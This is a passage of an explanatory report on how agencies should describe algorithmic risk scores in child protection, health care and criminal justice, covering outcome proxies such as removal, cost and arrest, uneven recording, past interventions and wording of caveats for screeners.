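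CANS is unusually easy to manipulate, because caseworkers supply the answers and a higher score brings money that may keep a child in a stable home. Allegheny's software, by contrast, takes most of its inputs from existing databases, and screeners cannot edit the score. A screener who learns that a parent's months in jail count still cannot change that number. She could, however, influence the score through her choice of which people to add to the report and which allegation categories to select.

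Workers had discovered both without any official explanation. They knew from their test runs that adding a relative could change the score. One worker, who correctly believed that allegations counted, was careful not to "go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise the score unfairly. Secrecy thus failed to hide the inputs workers could alter and left them confused about many they could not. Kawakami and colleagues say only that it is unclear whether the policy achieved its purpose. Nobody appears to have compared an office that discloses its factors with one that does not. A worker who knew the exact weights might manipulate a score more precisely than one with a rough theory.

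An analytics lead at a tax agency gave Veale and colleagues a different reason for withholding details. The agency told its auditors what the model predicted, such as bankruptcy within six months, and which group of businesses it covered, but not why the model had picked a particular business. The lead worried that auditors who knew the risk indicators would investigate based on those indicators instead of following the model's output, which the agency believed it could check for bias. Without falsifying anything, an auditor who learned that late filing raised the score might start to suspect everyone who filed late.

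The same agency gave its call-centre staff much more explanation. A new model had begun to flag deductions that the agency had often allowed by mistake in earlier years, and so many taxpayers rang to complain that the agency had to build a tool that gave operators an explanation for each caller. Unlike an auditor, who is deciding whom to investigate, an operator has to justify a decision the agency has already made, and a description of the target population is hardly enough for that.

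Allegheny could follow the same principle. Screeners have to correct the score for what it leaves out, so they need to know which records and which people it includes. They need the exact weights much less. The county could also check for reports where someone ran the tool repeatedly with different relatives, which would address manipulation without hiding the score's inputs from the rest of the office.

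### Problems that explanations cannot solve

Some of what workers need is not information about the model. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, began with an English organisation that was using a model in a programme to prevent falls among older people. They carried out more than 100 hours of observation and 53 interviews between December 2022 and May 2023. They then reviewed 22 studies of similar tools in use, including the Allegheny interviews, and held workshops with 15 practitioners. From this they drew up a list of eleven problems:

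- When staff gather data, records may be inconsistent, the workplace may spoil the data (as when clinics photograph eyes in rooms that are too bright), or the law or ethics may restrict access.
- When they interpret the output, they may know things that the model does not, care about a different outcome from the one it predicts, or never receive the output at all.
- When they act, they may want to know about causes, which the model cannot tell them, or discover that colleagues disagree about the organisation's values.
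- At any stage, the tool may disrupt how people communicate, be hard to understand, or create extra work.

A better explanation could plausibly help with about four of these: poor understanding, information missing from the model, mismatched outcomes, and the wish for causes. Reinmund and colleagues saw the wish for causes in the falls programme. People there used the most important factors to anticipate which services a person would need, then found that services could not change those factors. A sentence on the screen saying so might have spared them the effort.

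In one of the reviewed studies, software produced medical histories for clinicians, but overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver the reports, so rewording them would not have helped. A developer who only asked the clinicians what they wanted explained could have spent months improving a document that never reached them.

### Questions a worker should be able to answer

A worker should be able to answer the following questions about the case she is handling. An agency can use them to plan training or to decide what information to show beside the score.

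1. *What event does the score predict, and over what period?* An Allegheny supervisor worried that screeners might take a prediction about the next two years for a warning of immediate danger.
2. *Which records does it use?* Screeners did not know whether the tool drew on databases that they could not open, and one supervisor blamed high scores on welfare records that the model no longer used.
3. *Whose records does it include?* Workers wanted to know which people had raised a score and by how much. One wondered whether dead relatives counted.
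4. *Has it already taken the current allegation into account?* Several Allegheny workers thought that the allegation had little or no effect.
5. *What do I know about this case that the model does not?* Workers corrected scores using facts such as a jailed father's lack of contact with his child. Reinmund and colleagues found the same reliance on outside knowledge in health care.
6. *Why might the score change if I run it again?* A drop from 14 to 7 with no obvious cause added to one supervisor's distrust.
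7. *What should I do with a score in the middle of the range?* Allegheny's workers mostly ignored these scores.
8. *Would changing this factor help the person?* Staff in the English falls programme tried to choose services from a list of factors that had been useful only for prediction.
9. *How will what I record affect later predictions?* A police modeller told Veale and colleagues that officers had looked for human trafficking at car washes after a tip-off. The model learned from the resulting records and began to predict trafficking at car washes.
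10. *When may I disagree with the score, and what happens if I do?* Some Allegheny workers followed scores they thought were wrong because they believed that managers were counting overrides.
11. *How do I explain my decision to the person who has to act on it?* Supervisors could not easily tell caseworkers why they had ordered an investigation.
12. *Whom do I tell if a score looks wrong, and will they answer?* Allegheny's software has a function for reporting surprising scores. Some workers stopped using it because the replies only explained why the score was right.

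## Saying what outcome the model predicts

Workers need to know first which outcome a score predicts, because every later statement about the score refers to that outcome. When a county reports that 48 percent of its flags were correct, it means that the predicted outcome occurred in 48 percent of the flagged cases. The factors that raised a score are reasons to expect that outcome and no other.

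### Five parts of a complete statement

Vaithianathan and colleagues defined the outcome for Douglas County's tool as "removal or placement within 24 months if screened in", where "screened in" means that the county investigates. This definition gives the event, the time window and the cases counted. Elsewhere in the same document, they describe the score as the likelihood that a child in a referral will be removed within two years. This version is easier to read, but it omits the condition, so a screener could take the score as a forecast of what will happen if nobody investigates the family.

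A complete statement also has to say who records the event and what the agency may do before it happens. For Allegheny's tool, the five parts are:

| Part | In Allegheny | What a reader may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| The event | A court orders a child's removal from home | The score predicts abuse or injury |
| Who records it | Officials, after a court has made the order | The event happens independently of what officials do |
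| The time window | Two years from the report | The danger is immediate |
| The cases counted | Past reports that the county investigated | The figures also describe families the county left alone |
| What the agency may do in between | Visit, offer services or close the case | The score shows what would happen without any help |

For a report with the "high-risk protocol" label, a good statement might be:

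> The county has investigated many past reports with this label. Its records show that in about 48 of every 100, a court ordered a child's removal from home within two years. During that time the county could visit the family, offer services or close the case. The score does not estimate whether a child is in danger today.

(The 48 comes from the developers' test of the tool's second version, so the county would have to update it whenever the model or the threshold changed.)

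A misleading statement might be:

> This child has a high risk of serious harm in the next two years.

Only the two-year period in this statement is correct. The statement gives the outcome as harm, but the event in the records is a court order. It omits that the figures come from families the county investigated. It refers to "this child", although the score may be a sibling's. It also says "high" without giving a number, so a reader could assume 90 percent and be far off, with no way to tell from the sentence.

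### Other outcomes a county could predict

Models can predict outcomes other than removal. In Douglas County, the developers tried four outcomes: removal within 12 or 24 months of a report the county investigated, and a new report within 12 or 24 months of one it did not investigate. In New Zealand, *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, by Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, used a model that predicted whether child protection services would confirm that a child had been maltreated. A county could also try to predict serious injury directly.

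| Outcome | What it measures | How often it occurs | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New report | Someone contacts the hotline about the child again | At least as often as removal among children whose report the county closed, since removal normally requires a new report first | The agency can observe it whether or not it investigated the first report | People report families where nothing is wrong and miss others where something is |
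| Confirmed maltreatment | An official concludes that abuse or neglect took place | Rarely, in the general population in any one year | It is the agency's most direct record of maltreatment | It requires an investigation and depends on the official's judgement |
| Removal | A court orders the child out of the home | In about 21 of every 100 investigated reports in Allegheny, within two years | It is serious, clearly dated and common enough to model | It depends on what the agency and court do, and excludes children who were helped at home |
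| Serious injury | A hospital or agency records severe physical harm | After about 4 of every 1,000 child-referrals in the Denver area | It is the closest to what people fear | It is very rare, and neglect often leaves no injury |

The rates come from different places and periods, so they can be compared only roughly. The Denver figure is based on 221,519 child-referrals, of which 957 preceded a severe, near-fatal or fatal incident. Those 957 referrals involved only 432 children, whom the developers followed for up to two and a half years.

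The main practical objection to predicting injury is that serious injuries are rare. Suppose four of every 1,000 children were seriously injured, and a model flagged 50 children, including two of those four. The other 48 flags would be wrong. The model would also have few examples to learn from. Confirmed maltreatment is more common, but still rare enough to cause similar problems. In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) point out that its annual rate is so low that a prevention programme must serve many families before anyone can detect an effect.

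New reports are common, but they may reflect the callers more than the child. People are more likely to report poor families and families of colour again, regardless of the true risk to the child, according to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022). A model that predicted new reports would learn that pattern. However, an agency learns of new reports about every family, while it can observe removals only among families it has investigated.

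### The dispute over removal

Allegheny's developers argue that removal is "a reasonable proxy for child harm" because children with high scores are also more likely to be hurt. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020), by Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, compared the tool's scores with hospital records. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate* reports abuse-related injury rates of 2.0 per 1,000 high-risk children and 0.2 per 1,000 low-risk children. Reassuringly, the scores had no link with cancer. If high-scoring children simply appeared in hospital records more often for every reason, they would probably have had more cancer diagnoses too.

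A tenfold difference is good evidence that the scores are related to harm, but it doesn't justify telling a screener that a high-scoring child will probably be injured. Of every 1,000 high-risk children, 998 had no recorded injury of this kind.

The developers made a similar check in the Denver area. About 27 percent of the severe, near-fatal or fatal incidents involved a child who had scored 19 or 20 on a report more than 60 days earlier. Those scores cover the top tenth of referrals, so 27 percent is more than would be expected by chance. The comparison slightly favors the tool, though, because the developers used the highest score for any child with several earlier reports. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents involved children with no such earlier score.

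Critics reply that a model fitted to removals predicts what the agency will do. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the county's involvement was bound to increase the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in other public services, where proxies often capture how an institution responded to a problem instead of the problem itself. For example, admission to intensive care is an imperfect measure of how ill a COVID-19 patient is, because it also depends on whether a bed is free. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) also questions the hospital evidence, because agencies are likely to intervene in families they consider high-risk.

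Two findings from Douglas County count against the simplest version of this criticism, that investigating a family itself leads to removal. When the developers scored old referrals, they found that the county had investigated 46 percent of children with a score of 1, and that only 0.3 percent of those children were removed within two years. The county had also declined to investigate over 40 percent of children with a score of 20. Of those children, 27 percent were reported again and removed within two years, and an investigation of the original referral can't have caused those removals because there was none.

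A subtler version of the criticism still applies. A family's long history with the agency raises its score, and an investigator who reads the same history may be quicker to seek removal. The prediction would then come true partly because the model and the investigator relied on the same records. Removal figures cannot rule this out, and the Denver incidents are only a partial check because they come from the child welfare system's own files. The hospital comparison is stronger evidence because doctors, not caseworkers, recorded the injuries.

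An agency can describe its tool accurately without settling this dispute. *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, a news article from AUT, the developers' university, says that the tool was trained to predict removal and that children it identifies as at risk are also more likely to go to hospital for injury, abuse or self-harm. Critics of the tool could accept that description, but not "the score is the child's risk of harm", because that defines the score as something it is only correlated with.

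The link between removal and harm may also be weaker for some groups than for others. In the Denver data, Black children were removed about as often as other children with the same score. But children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as lower-scoring children to have a fatal or near-fatal incident, while among Black children the ratio was 1.4. There were too few incidents for the difference between groups to be statistically significant, but the developers still advised vigilance and wanted call screeners to know about the difference.

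### When the proxy was cost and the goal was health

The clearest measurement of how far a proxy can depart from its goal comes from health care. American hospitals and insurers use commercial models to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these models cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

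The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost seems a reasonable substitute for need, since sicker people generally need more care and insurers already have detailed cost records. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for their patients above the 55th percentile.

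The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This was because about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, distance from care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The model did not use race, so removing race from the data could not have solved the problem.

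To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers built new models from the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1 percent of the patients in the top 3 percent were Black. When it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year, 26.7 percent were. The chronic-conditions model predicted spending less accurately, and its top group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model.

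The larger change given in the paper's abstract, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a different exercise. The researchers started with the original model's choices and replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. The result shows the size of the gap in health, not what the hospital would have achieved by switching to a model that predicts chronic conditions.

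Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 percent. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised it to 29.2 percent.

A hospital that told its doctors the score measured "health needs" would have misled them, even though every accuracy figure for cost was correct. "Expected medical spending next year" is just as easy to understand, and it gives a doctor a reason to ask which of her patients receive less care than they need. The study did not test whether that wording would have changed anyone's choices, so there is better evidence for changing the outcome the model predicts. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer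 confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The company then worked with the researchers on a model that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

### Long-term risk and present danger

A proxy can also fail because the person using it is trying to answer a different question. Allegheny's screeners mostly want to know whether a child is safe now, while their tool estimates the chance of removal from home over two years. If a neighbour reports that a four-year-old has been alone in a flat since the morning, and the family has had no previous contact with any agency, the score may well be low even though someone needs to come today. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues about the opposite case, in which a 15- or 16-year-old with a long history gets a high score although the only complaint is that he has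 been skipping school.

County managers saw this partly as a matter of trust. In 2018, a deputy director complained that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation instead of the child's risk a year or two later. But Kawakami and colleagues found that some workers thought long-term risk had no place in a screening decision, however accurately anyone could predict it. Others thought it could complement their own focus on safety but did not know how to combine the two.

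Some evidence supports the view that the two are complementary. Before Douglas County introduced its tool, staff worked through recent referrals with scores attached. The developers reported a strong consensus that the scores helped the team look beyond the details of the allegation and consider the family's history. But these were practice cases, and the developers were reporting on their own tool.

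Douglas County also avoids part of the conflict, though not by design, because the state's computer system matches new referrals with existing records overnight. The score is not available until the day after the call, so staff have to make urgent decisions without it. Trainers there also told staff that the score did not show whether an allegation met the standard for opening a case or confirming maltreatment. In Allegheny the screener can run the tool before making her recommendation, so it is more important to explain to her that neither a low nor a high score shows whether a child is safe today.

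If managers want screeners to investigate a family because of what may happen next year, they need to say so in the screening rules. Otherwise, even a screener who fully understands the score may reasonably ignore it, because clearer wording doesn't settle how much weight long-term risk deserves.

### One outcome for several goals

A child protection agency wants to respond to immediate danger, prevent long-term neglect, get help to families and avoid needless investigations. A model that predicts one event can serve some of these goals well and others badly. This can lead to omitted-payoff bias, where the model performs well when analysts test it on the event it predicts, but decisions based on it serve the agency's goals as a whole less well than the test suggested.

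A model that predicts whether a child will be removed from home is most likely to miss children who are at risk but could stay there safely with help. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, found cases that hotline workers treated as high-risk but such a model did not. They warn that an agency that came to investigate mainly families likely to be separated would miss children it could help in other ways. Families would also have good reason to see any visit as a threat.

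Predicting removal may also be a poor way to find overlooked families. An Allegheny screener said the county had always described the tool as a way to identify families who might "slip through the cracks". But the tool flagged some families that the office already investigated every time someone reported them.

Tax collection is a simpler example. A tax agency may want to recover money, deter cheating and treat taxpayers fairly. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe research on the US Internal Revenue Service, which disproportionately audits people on low incomes, although people on high incomes misreport more of the tax they owe. Audits of poorer people cost less. Researchers changed the predicted outcome from the probability that a taxpayer had misreported income to the amount misreported, and this distributed audits much more fairly across income groups without a separate fairness rule.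 Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude that the predicted outcome is often a policy choice, which developers should not make alone. A legislator who hears only that a model "detects tax errors" would not know that it could have been built to predict a different outcome.

One response is to build several goals into the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a model on hotline workers' past decisions in cases where their method suggested that workers would consistently decide the same way, and on whether the child was removed in all other cases. The new model was much better at identifying the high-risk cases that the removal model had missed. They acknowledge the weakness of this approach, which is that workers can agree because they share a prejudice.

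A combined outcome is also harder to explain than a single one. A screener can picture "a court will order removal within two years," and an auditor can count how often it happens. They can't do the same with "either a court will order removal, or experienced workers would agree that the case needs investigating." Giving each outcome its own score, as Allegheny's first version did, avoids this problem but leaves the worker to decide how much each score should count. An agency that keeps a single, simple outcome should be open about the goals that outcome leaves out.

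Coston and colleagues suggest an exercise that could help an agency find cases where the recorded outcome differs from what it wants to know. Before looking at the data, officials imagine an oracle who can answer any question about the future, and write down what they would ask. For a hotline, the question might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Officials then compare that question with the outcomes in their records and consider for which families the answers are likely to differ. If the recorded outcome is removal from the home, they would probably list children whose homes could become safe with some help, and children who are being harmed in families that nobody has investigated.

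## How errors in measuring the outcome change the explanation

Once an agency knows where its recorded outcome differs from real harm, it should also ask how those differences affect the model's factors. If the records miss harm more often in some families than in others, or if past help protected the families most at risk, an accurate explanation of the model can still mislead a caseworker about who is in danger.

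### Uneven recording

In a hypothetical example, two groups, A and B, each contain 1,000 families. Harm is equally common in both, but officials hear about more of it in group B, perhaps because those families see more teachers, doctors and benefit officers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families in which a child comes to harm | 100 | 100 |
| Share of that harm that officials record | 40% | 80% |
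| Recorded cases | 40 | 80 |
| Recorded rate | 4% | 8% |

Analysts who fit a model to these records see only the 40 and the 80. Many models express the effect of a factor as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Here they are 0.04/0.96, or about 0.042, in group A and 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087, in group B, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. Membership of group B therefore appears in the model as a risk factor that roughly doubles the odds, although the true odds are the same in both groups.

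An explanation that lists "family is in group B" among the reasons for a high score would be accurate, because that factor did raise the score, but a caseworker would probably take it to mean that children in group B are in more danger, which is false.

The usual test, checking the model on records that analysts held back, would not expose the mistake because those records have the same gaps. About 8 percent of group B would have recorded harm there too, just as the model predicted. Leaving group membership out of the model may not help much either, because other factors that differ between the groups, such as postcode, can take its place.

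The problem arises because officials record a different share of the harm in each group. If they recorded 40 percent of it in both groups, both recorded rates would be 4 percent. The model would understate harm in both groups, but it would not single out either one.

### Past help that worked

Suppose that in a high-risk group of 1,000 families, a child would come to harm in 30 percent of families without help, and that help cuts this rate to 10 percent. The agency helps 800 of the families, and a child comes to harm in 80 of them. A child also comes to harm in 60 of the 200 families that get no help. The recorded rate is therefore 140 in 1,000, or 14 percent.

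In another group, nobody received help and the rate is 15 percent. A model fitted to the records ranks this group as slightly riskier, even though the high-risk group would suffer twice as much harm without help. The records are all correct, but they show what happened after the agency stepped in, while a screener wants to know what will happen if she closes the report.

Acting on the explanation could then hurt children. Suppose managers read that a trait of the high-risk group, such as having a parent in drug treatment, is associated with lower risk, and they move the help elsewhere. A child would then come to harm in 300 of every 1,000 families, up from 140. Coston and colleagues warn that in child protection, a model that ignores the effect of past investigations will screen out families who are likely to benefit from services.

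### A causal framework for proxies

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, put both problems into one diagram of causes. It separates the outcome that officials care about, *Y\**, from the recorded proxy that the model predicts, *Y*. Past decisions, *D*, depended on the factors in the records, *X*, and also on information that only the worker had, *Z*, such as details a caller gave by telephone. Where a decision can change what happens next, arrows run from *D* to both *Y\** and *Y*. The diagram yields five sources of error:

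| Source of error | How it arises | In child protection screening |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | *Y* differs systematically from *Y\** | The county records removals from home, not harm |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | Services that follow an investigation can prevent a removal |
| Selective labels | Analysts can observe the outcome only after one of the possible decisions | The county does not learn whether an investigation would have led to removal in the families it left alone |
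| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some groups, so the outcome data contain too many or too few of them | Screeners investigated some kinds of family more often than others |
| Confounding | Something outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome | A caller's description of the home prompted an investigation and also reflected real danger |

Outcome measurement error can affect any model that predicts a proxy. The other four problems arise only where decisions affect outcomes or determine which outcomes are observed. Decisions do this in child protection, but not in one of the paper's laboratory tasks, where people used a model's advice to guess the number of jellybeans in a picture.

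Guerdan and colleagues also distinguish kinds of measurement error. Purely random errors do the least damage, while errors that depend on a person's characteristics do more and produced the false odds ratio of 2.1.

Every predictive model assumes some relationship between *Y* and *Y\**, though analysts often leave it unstated. They cannot test the assumption on held-back records, because nobody has recorded *Y\**. Guerdan and colleagues note that the developers of Allegheny's tool wanted to assess a child's "latent risk" before the county intervened. But if services kept some of the investigated children at home, the model's weights may partly reflect how well those services worked.

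### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Uneven recording is easiest to study in criminal justice, where tools that estimate the risk of reoffending usually predict whether someone will be arrested again. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), evaluators have called many such tools objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same score. This argument assumes that people with the same arrest record have behaved the same way.

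Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, explain why it may not. Their argument is algebraic, but it can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose police make an arrest for one offence in five in a heavily policed neighbourhood and for one in ten elsewhere. Two people have four past arrests each. The first, who lives in the heavily policed neighbourhood, has committed about 20 offences, and the second, who lives elsewhere, about 40. Extreme behaviour tends to move back towards the average, so suppose they go on to commit 25 and 35 offences. Police will then arrest the first person about five times and the second three or four times. A model that uses neighbourhood as a factor would correctly predict more arrests for the first person, who commits fewer offences.

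Adding data can make a model worse, though analysts often assume it can only help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that analysts should leave out a factor if, among people who are alike on the other factors, it is associated with more of the recorded outcome but less of the true one, or the reverse. They also tested this on a synthetic version of the data from the health-cost study, where a model that predicted costs from patients' current health alone found more high-need patients than one that also used past costs and demographic details.

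Whether arrest records exaggerate the risk from Black defendants depends on the offence. There is ample evidence that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences, but *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite for violent crime. The paper examined about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of incidents with a White offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. For robbery, the figures were 36 and 19 percent. For rape and murder, the gaps were small.

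Much of the difference came from where the crimes took place. Police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89 percent of the offenders were Black, and in 54 percent of those in and around Nashville, where 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. A model trained on arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate violence by people in Memphis. Only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest, so a rearrest score may also understate the danger from sex offenders. All these figures leave out unreported crimes, and in 2019 people reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police.

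*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much unrecorded offending affects the scores that four tools give to people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. The researchers then estimated each group's offences by dividing its arrests by an arrest rate from national surveys. For example, 30 arrests at a rate of one arrest per ten offences would imply 300 offences. When they added the missing offences to people's records and matched people again, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points.

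The exact size of that gap is uncertain, because national surveys may not apply to one Texas county and the researchers had to assume which people had committed the missing offences. Its direction may also seem to conflict with the findings on violent crime; one likely reason is that Zilka and colleagues also counted drug offences and drink-driving. A judge who hears only that "arrest data are biased" might mentally lower every Black defendant's score, which could be the wrong correction when the concern is robbery.

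Uneven recording can distort the factors as well as the outcome. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models two equally violent groups, one of which the police watch more closely. People in that group collect more arrests and pending charges, so a tool that counts these raises more false alarms about them.

### Whether language models notice the problem

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write the code for predictive models, so a mistake about the outcome can now enter the code before any official has discussed it. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic account for the effect of past decisions, using 9,240 answers to tasks about child protection, health care and job training.

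In the child protection task, the language model received a description of synthetic hotline records and had to write code predicting whether someone would report a child again within six months. The screener needs to know how likely another report is if the county does not investigate, but the records included children whose families the county had investigated and perhaps helped.

Without further guidance, the six older models addressed this problem in none of their 169 usable answers. Five newer models, available in September 2026, addressed it in 34 of 150 answers, or 23 percent. Their rate was 2 percent on the health care task and 78 percent on the job training task. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had been exposed to the job training data before, because it is famous in research on this problem.

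In 57 percent of their child protection answers, the newer models wrote that investigations affect later reports, but their code did not adjust for this. Most of these answers included a warning that the predictions did not show what would happen without an investigation. A less careful analyst might miss the warning, run the code and pass on the list of important factors. The screeners would then get an accurate explanation of how the prediction was made, even though it predicted the wrong outcome.

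Better instructions largely solved this problem. When the request explained in ordinary language how decisions affect outcomes and how the agency would use the predictions, the newer models wrote suitable code in at least 99 percent of answers, and the older models did so in just over half. When the request specified the target, the assumption and the method, both groups wrote suitable code in 99 to 100 percent of answers. But when it gave only the method, just 21 percent of answers from the newer models and 2 percent from the older ones named an assumption that the method depends on.

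Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six older models, graded all the answers, including its own, and nobody ran the code. But one of the researchers checked a sample and almost always agreed with the grades for the code. The study also did not test uneven recording, which is harder to fix because analysts cannot recover unrecorded harm by choosing different rows of the data.

### Checks and what they assume

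One method Zhang and Coston accepted was to fit the model only to people who had not received the intervention. In the invented example this gives the right answer, since 60 of the 200 unhelped families, or 30 percent, had a child who came to harm. The method works if the helped and unhelped families did not differ in any unrecorded way that affected the risk of harm. Suppose instead that workers had used unrecorded information from callers to choose the families in most danger, and that the rate of harm among the 200 they did not help was only 20 percent. The model would then estimate 20 percent for the whole group, which is too low.

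Analysts can use **sensitivity bounds** to test how much such an assumption matters. They choose a range for how much the helped families might have differed from the unhelped ones and recalculate at each end. In the original example, suppose that without help, the helped families' rate would have been between 0.5 and 1.5 times the unhelped families' rate, or 15 to 45 percent. The rate for the whole group without help would then be between 18 and 42 percent. Even 18 percent is above the other group's 15, so the ranking in the records is wrong throughout that range. The ranking would be right only if the helped families' rate without help were about 11 percent or lower, which would mean that help had barely reduced it. Someone who knows the families should choose the range, because the bounds depend on it.

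The same approach works for uneven recording. If the recorded rates of harm are 4 percent in group A and 8 percent in group B, and officials record the same share of harm in both groups, then group B has more harm. If they record twice as large a share in group B, the true rates are equal. If they record more than twice as large a share, group A has more harm. Officials who don't know the true figures may still be able to judge whether a twofold difference in recording is plausible.

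**Other outcome records** can reveal harm that the first set missed, as when Allegheny's developers compared scores with hospital injuries. But Coston and colleagues repeat a warning from social science that a second measure may share the limitations of the first. If doctors were quicker to suspect abuse in poor families, for example, hospital and county records could match and both be misleading. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest establishing the true outcome for a small sample of people, though even this would be difficult for neglect. The sample may be too small to train a model but large enough to show which factors are misleading.

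**Expert labels**, such as hotline workers' past decisions, can show what the recorded outcome misses, but only if experts are usually right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the data alone cannot show whether they are. They suggest checking whether the experts' consistent decisions affect demographic groups unevenly. Uneven effects could be a sign of shared prejudice but would not prove it.

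Even one worker's records can conflict. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared caseworkers' written notes in Washington State with the ratings the same workers had entered on a risk assessment form. In 31.5 percent of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the worker had entered "no risk" on the form. Some workers may have filled in the form badly, but the risk may also have changed between the two entries. An agency can use the comparison to find ratings it should look into, but it would need other evidence to decide which record is correct.

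### Wording the caveat

"The data may be biased" is true of almost every model, and a screener can do little with it. A caveat is more useful if it says which families it concerns and whether their scores are probably too high or too low. For uneven recording, it might read:

The county hears about more of the harm in families who use public services, so these families can get higher scores even when their children are in no more danger than other children.

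For past help:

> We helped many families like this one in the past, and that kept some children safe. If this family gets no help, the risk may be higher than the score indicates. A low score alone is not enough reason to close the report.

And for a judge in a city with arrest rates like those in Memphis:

> This score estimates the chance of a new arrest, not of a new crime. Police here make an arrest in about one in four of the assaults they record, so a person with a low score may still be likely to commit a new crime.

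Each of these makes a factual claim, so the agency needs evidence for it from one of the checks above. If the checks give conflicting results, the honest wording is "We do not know whether scores for these families are too high or too low." If they show that a particular factor is misleading, analysts should test whether the model does better without it before relying on a warning, which a busy screener may skip.

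There is little evidence on how people respond to caveats like these. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the recorded outcome as the true one, gave people no information that the model lacked, and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes. As of 2023, no experiment had examined how to distinguish justified doubts about a poorly chosen outcome from a general dislike of algorithms.

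## Explaining a risk score and its probability

A screener who knows that a score predicts removal from home still has to judge how likely removal is, because a score from 1 to 20 only ranks a child among other children. In Douglas County, a score below 9 meant that fewer than 5 in 100 children would enter out-of-home care, such as a foster home, within two years, while a score of 20 meant that about 35 in 100 would.

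### How a probability becomes a score

Vaithianathan and colleagues built Douglas County's scores as they had built Allegheny's, by ranking past child-referrals, in this case from the Denver area. If *F*(*p*) is the share of those referrals with a predicted probability of *p* or less, the rule is:

score = 20 × *F*(*p*), rounded up to a whole number

If 93 percent of past referrals had a probability no higher than a new child's, her score is 20 × 0.93 = 18.6, rounded up to 19.

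Ranks suit a manager who has enough investigators for only the riskiest tenth of referrals. They are a poor guide to the size of a risk, because probability doesn't rise evenly with the score. The chance of out-of-home care rises by less than 5 percentage points between scores of 1 and 8, and by more than 30 points between 8 and 20. The risk at a score of 20 is more than seven times the risk at a score of 8, although the score is only two and a half times as high.

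Because scores are based on rank, children with the same score can also have very different probabilities. If the cut-off for a 20 were a probability of 25 percent, children at 26 and 70 percent would both get a 20, while a child at 24 percent would get a lower score. The 35 in 100 is an average over everyone in the top group.

The same score can also mean different things in different counties. Douglas County is a wealthy suburb with a poverty rate of 3.7 percent, and because the cut-offs come from the whole Denver area, more of its children get low scores. A supervisor there would therefore be wrong to tell staff that a 20 is "the top 5 percent of our calls." In Allegheny, which uses the same scale, about 48 percent of referrals flagged at 18 or above ended in removal, a higher rate than Douglas County's figure for a 20. Part of the gap may exist because Allegheny's figure counts referrals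 while Douglas County's counts children, but a worker who moved between the two counties would still have to relearn what the scores mean.

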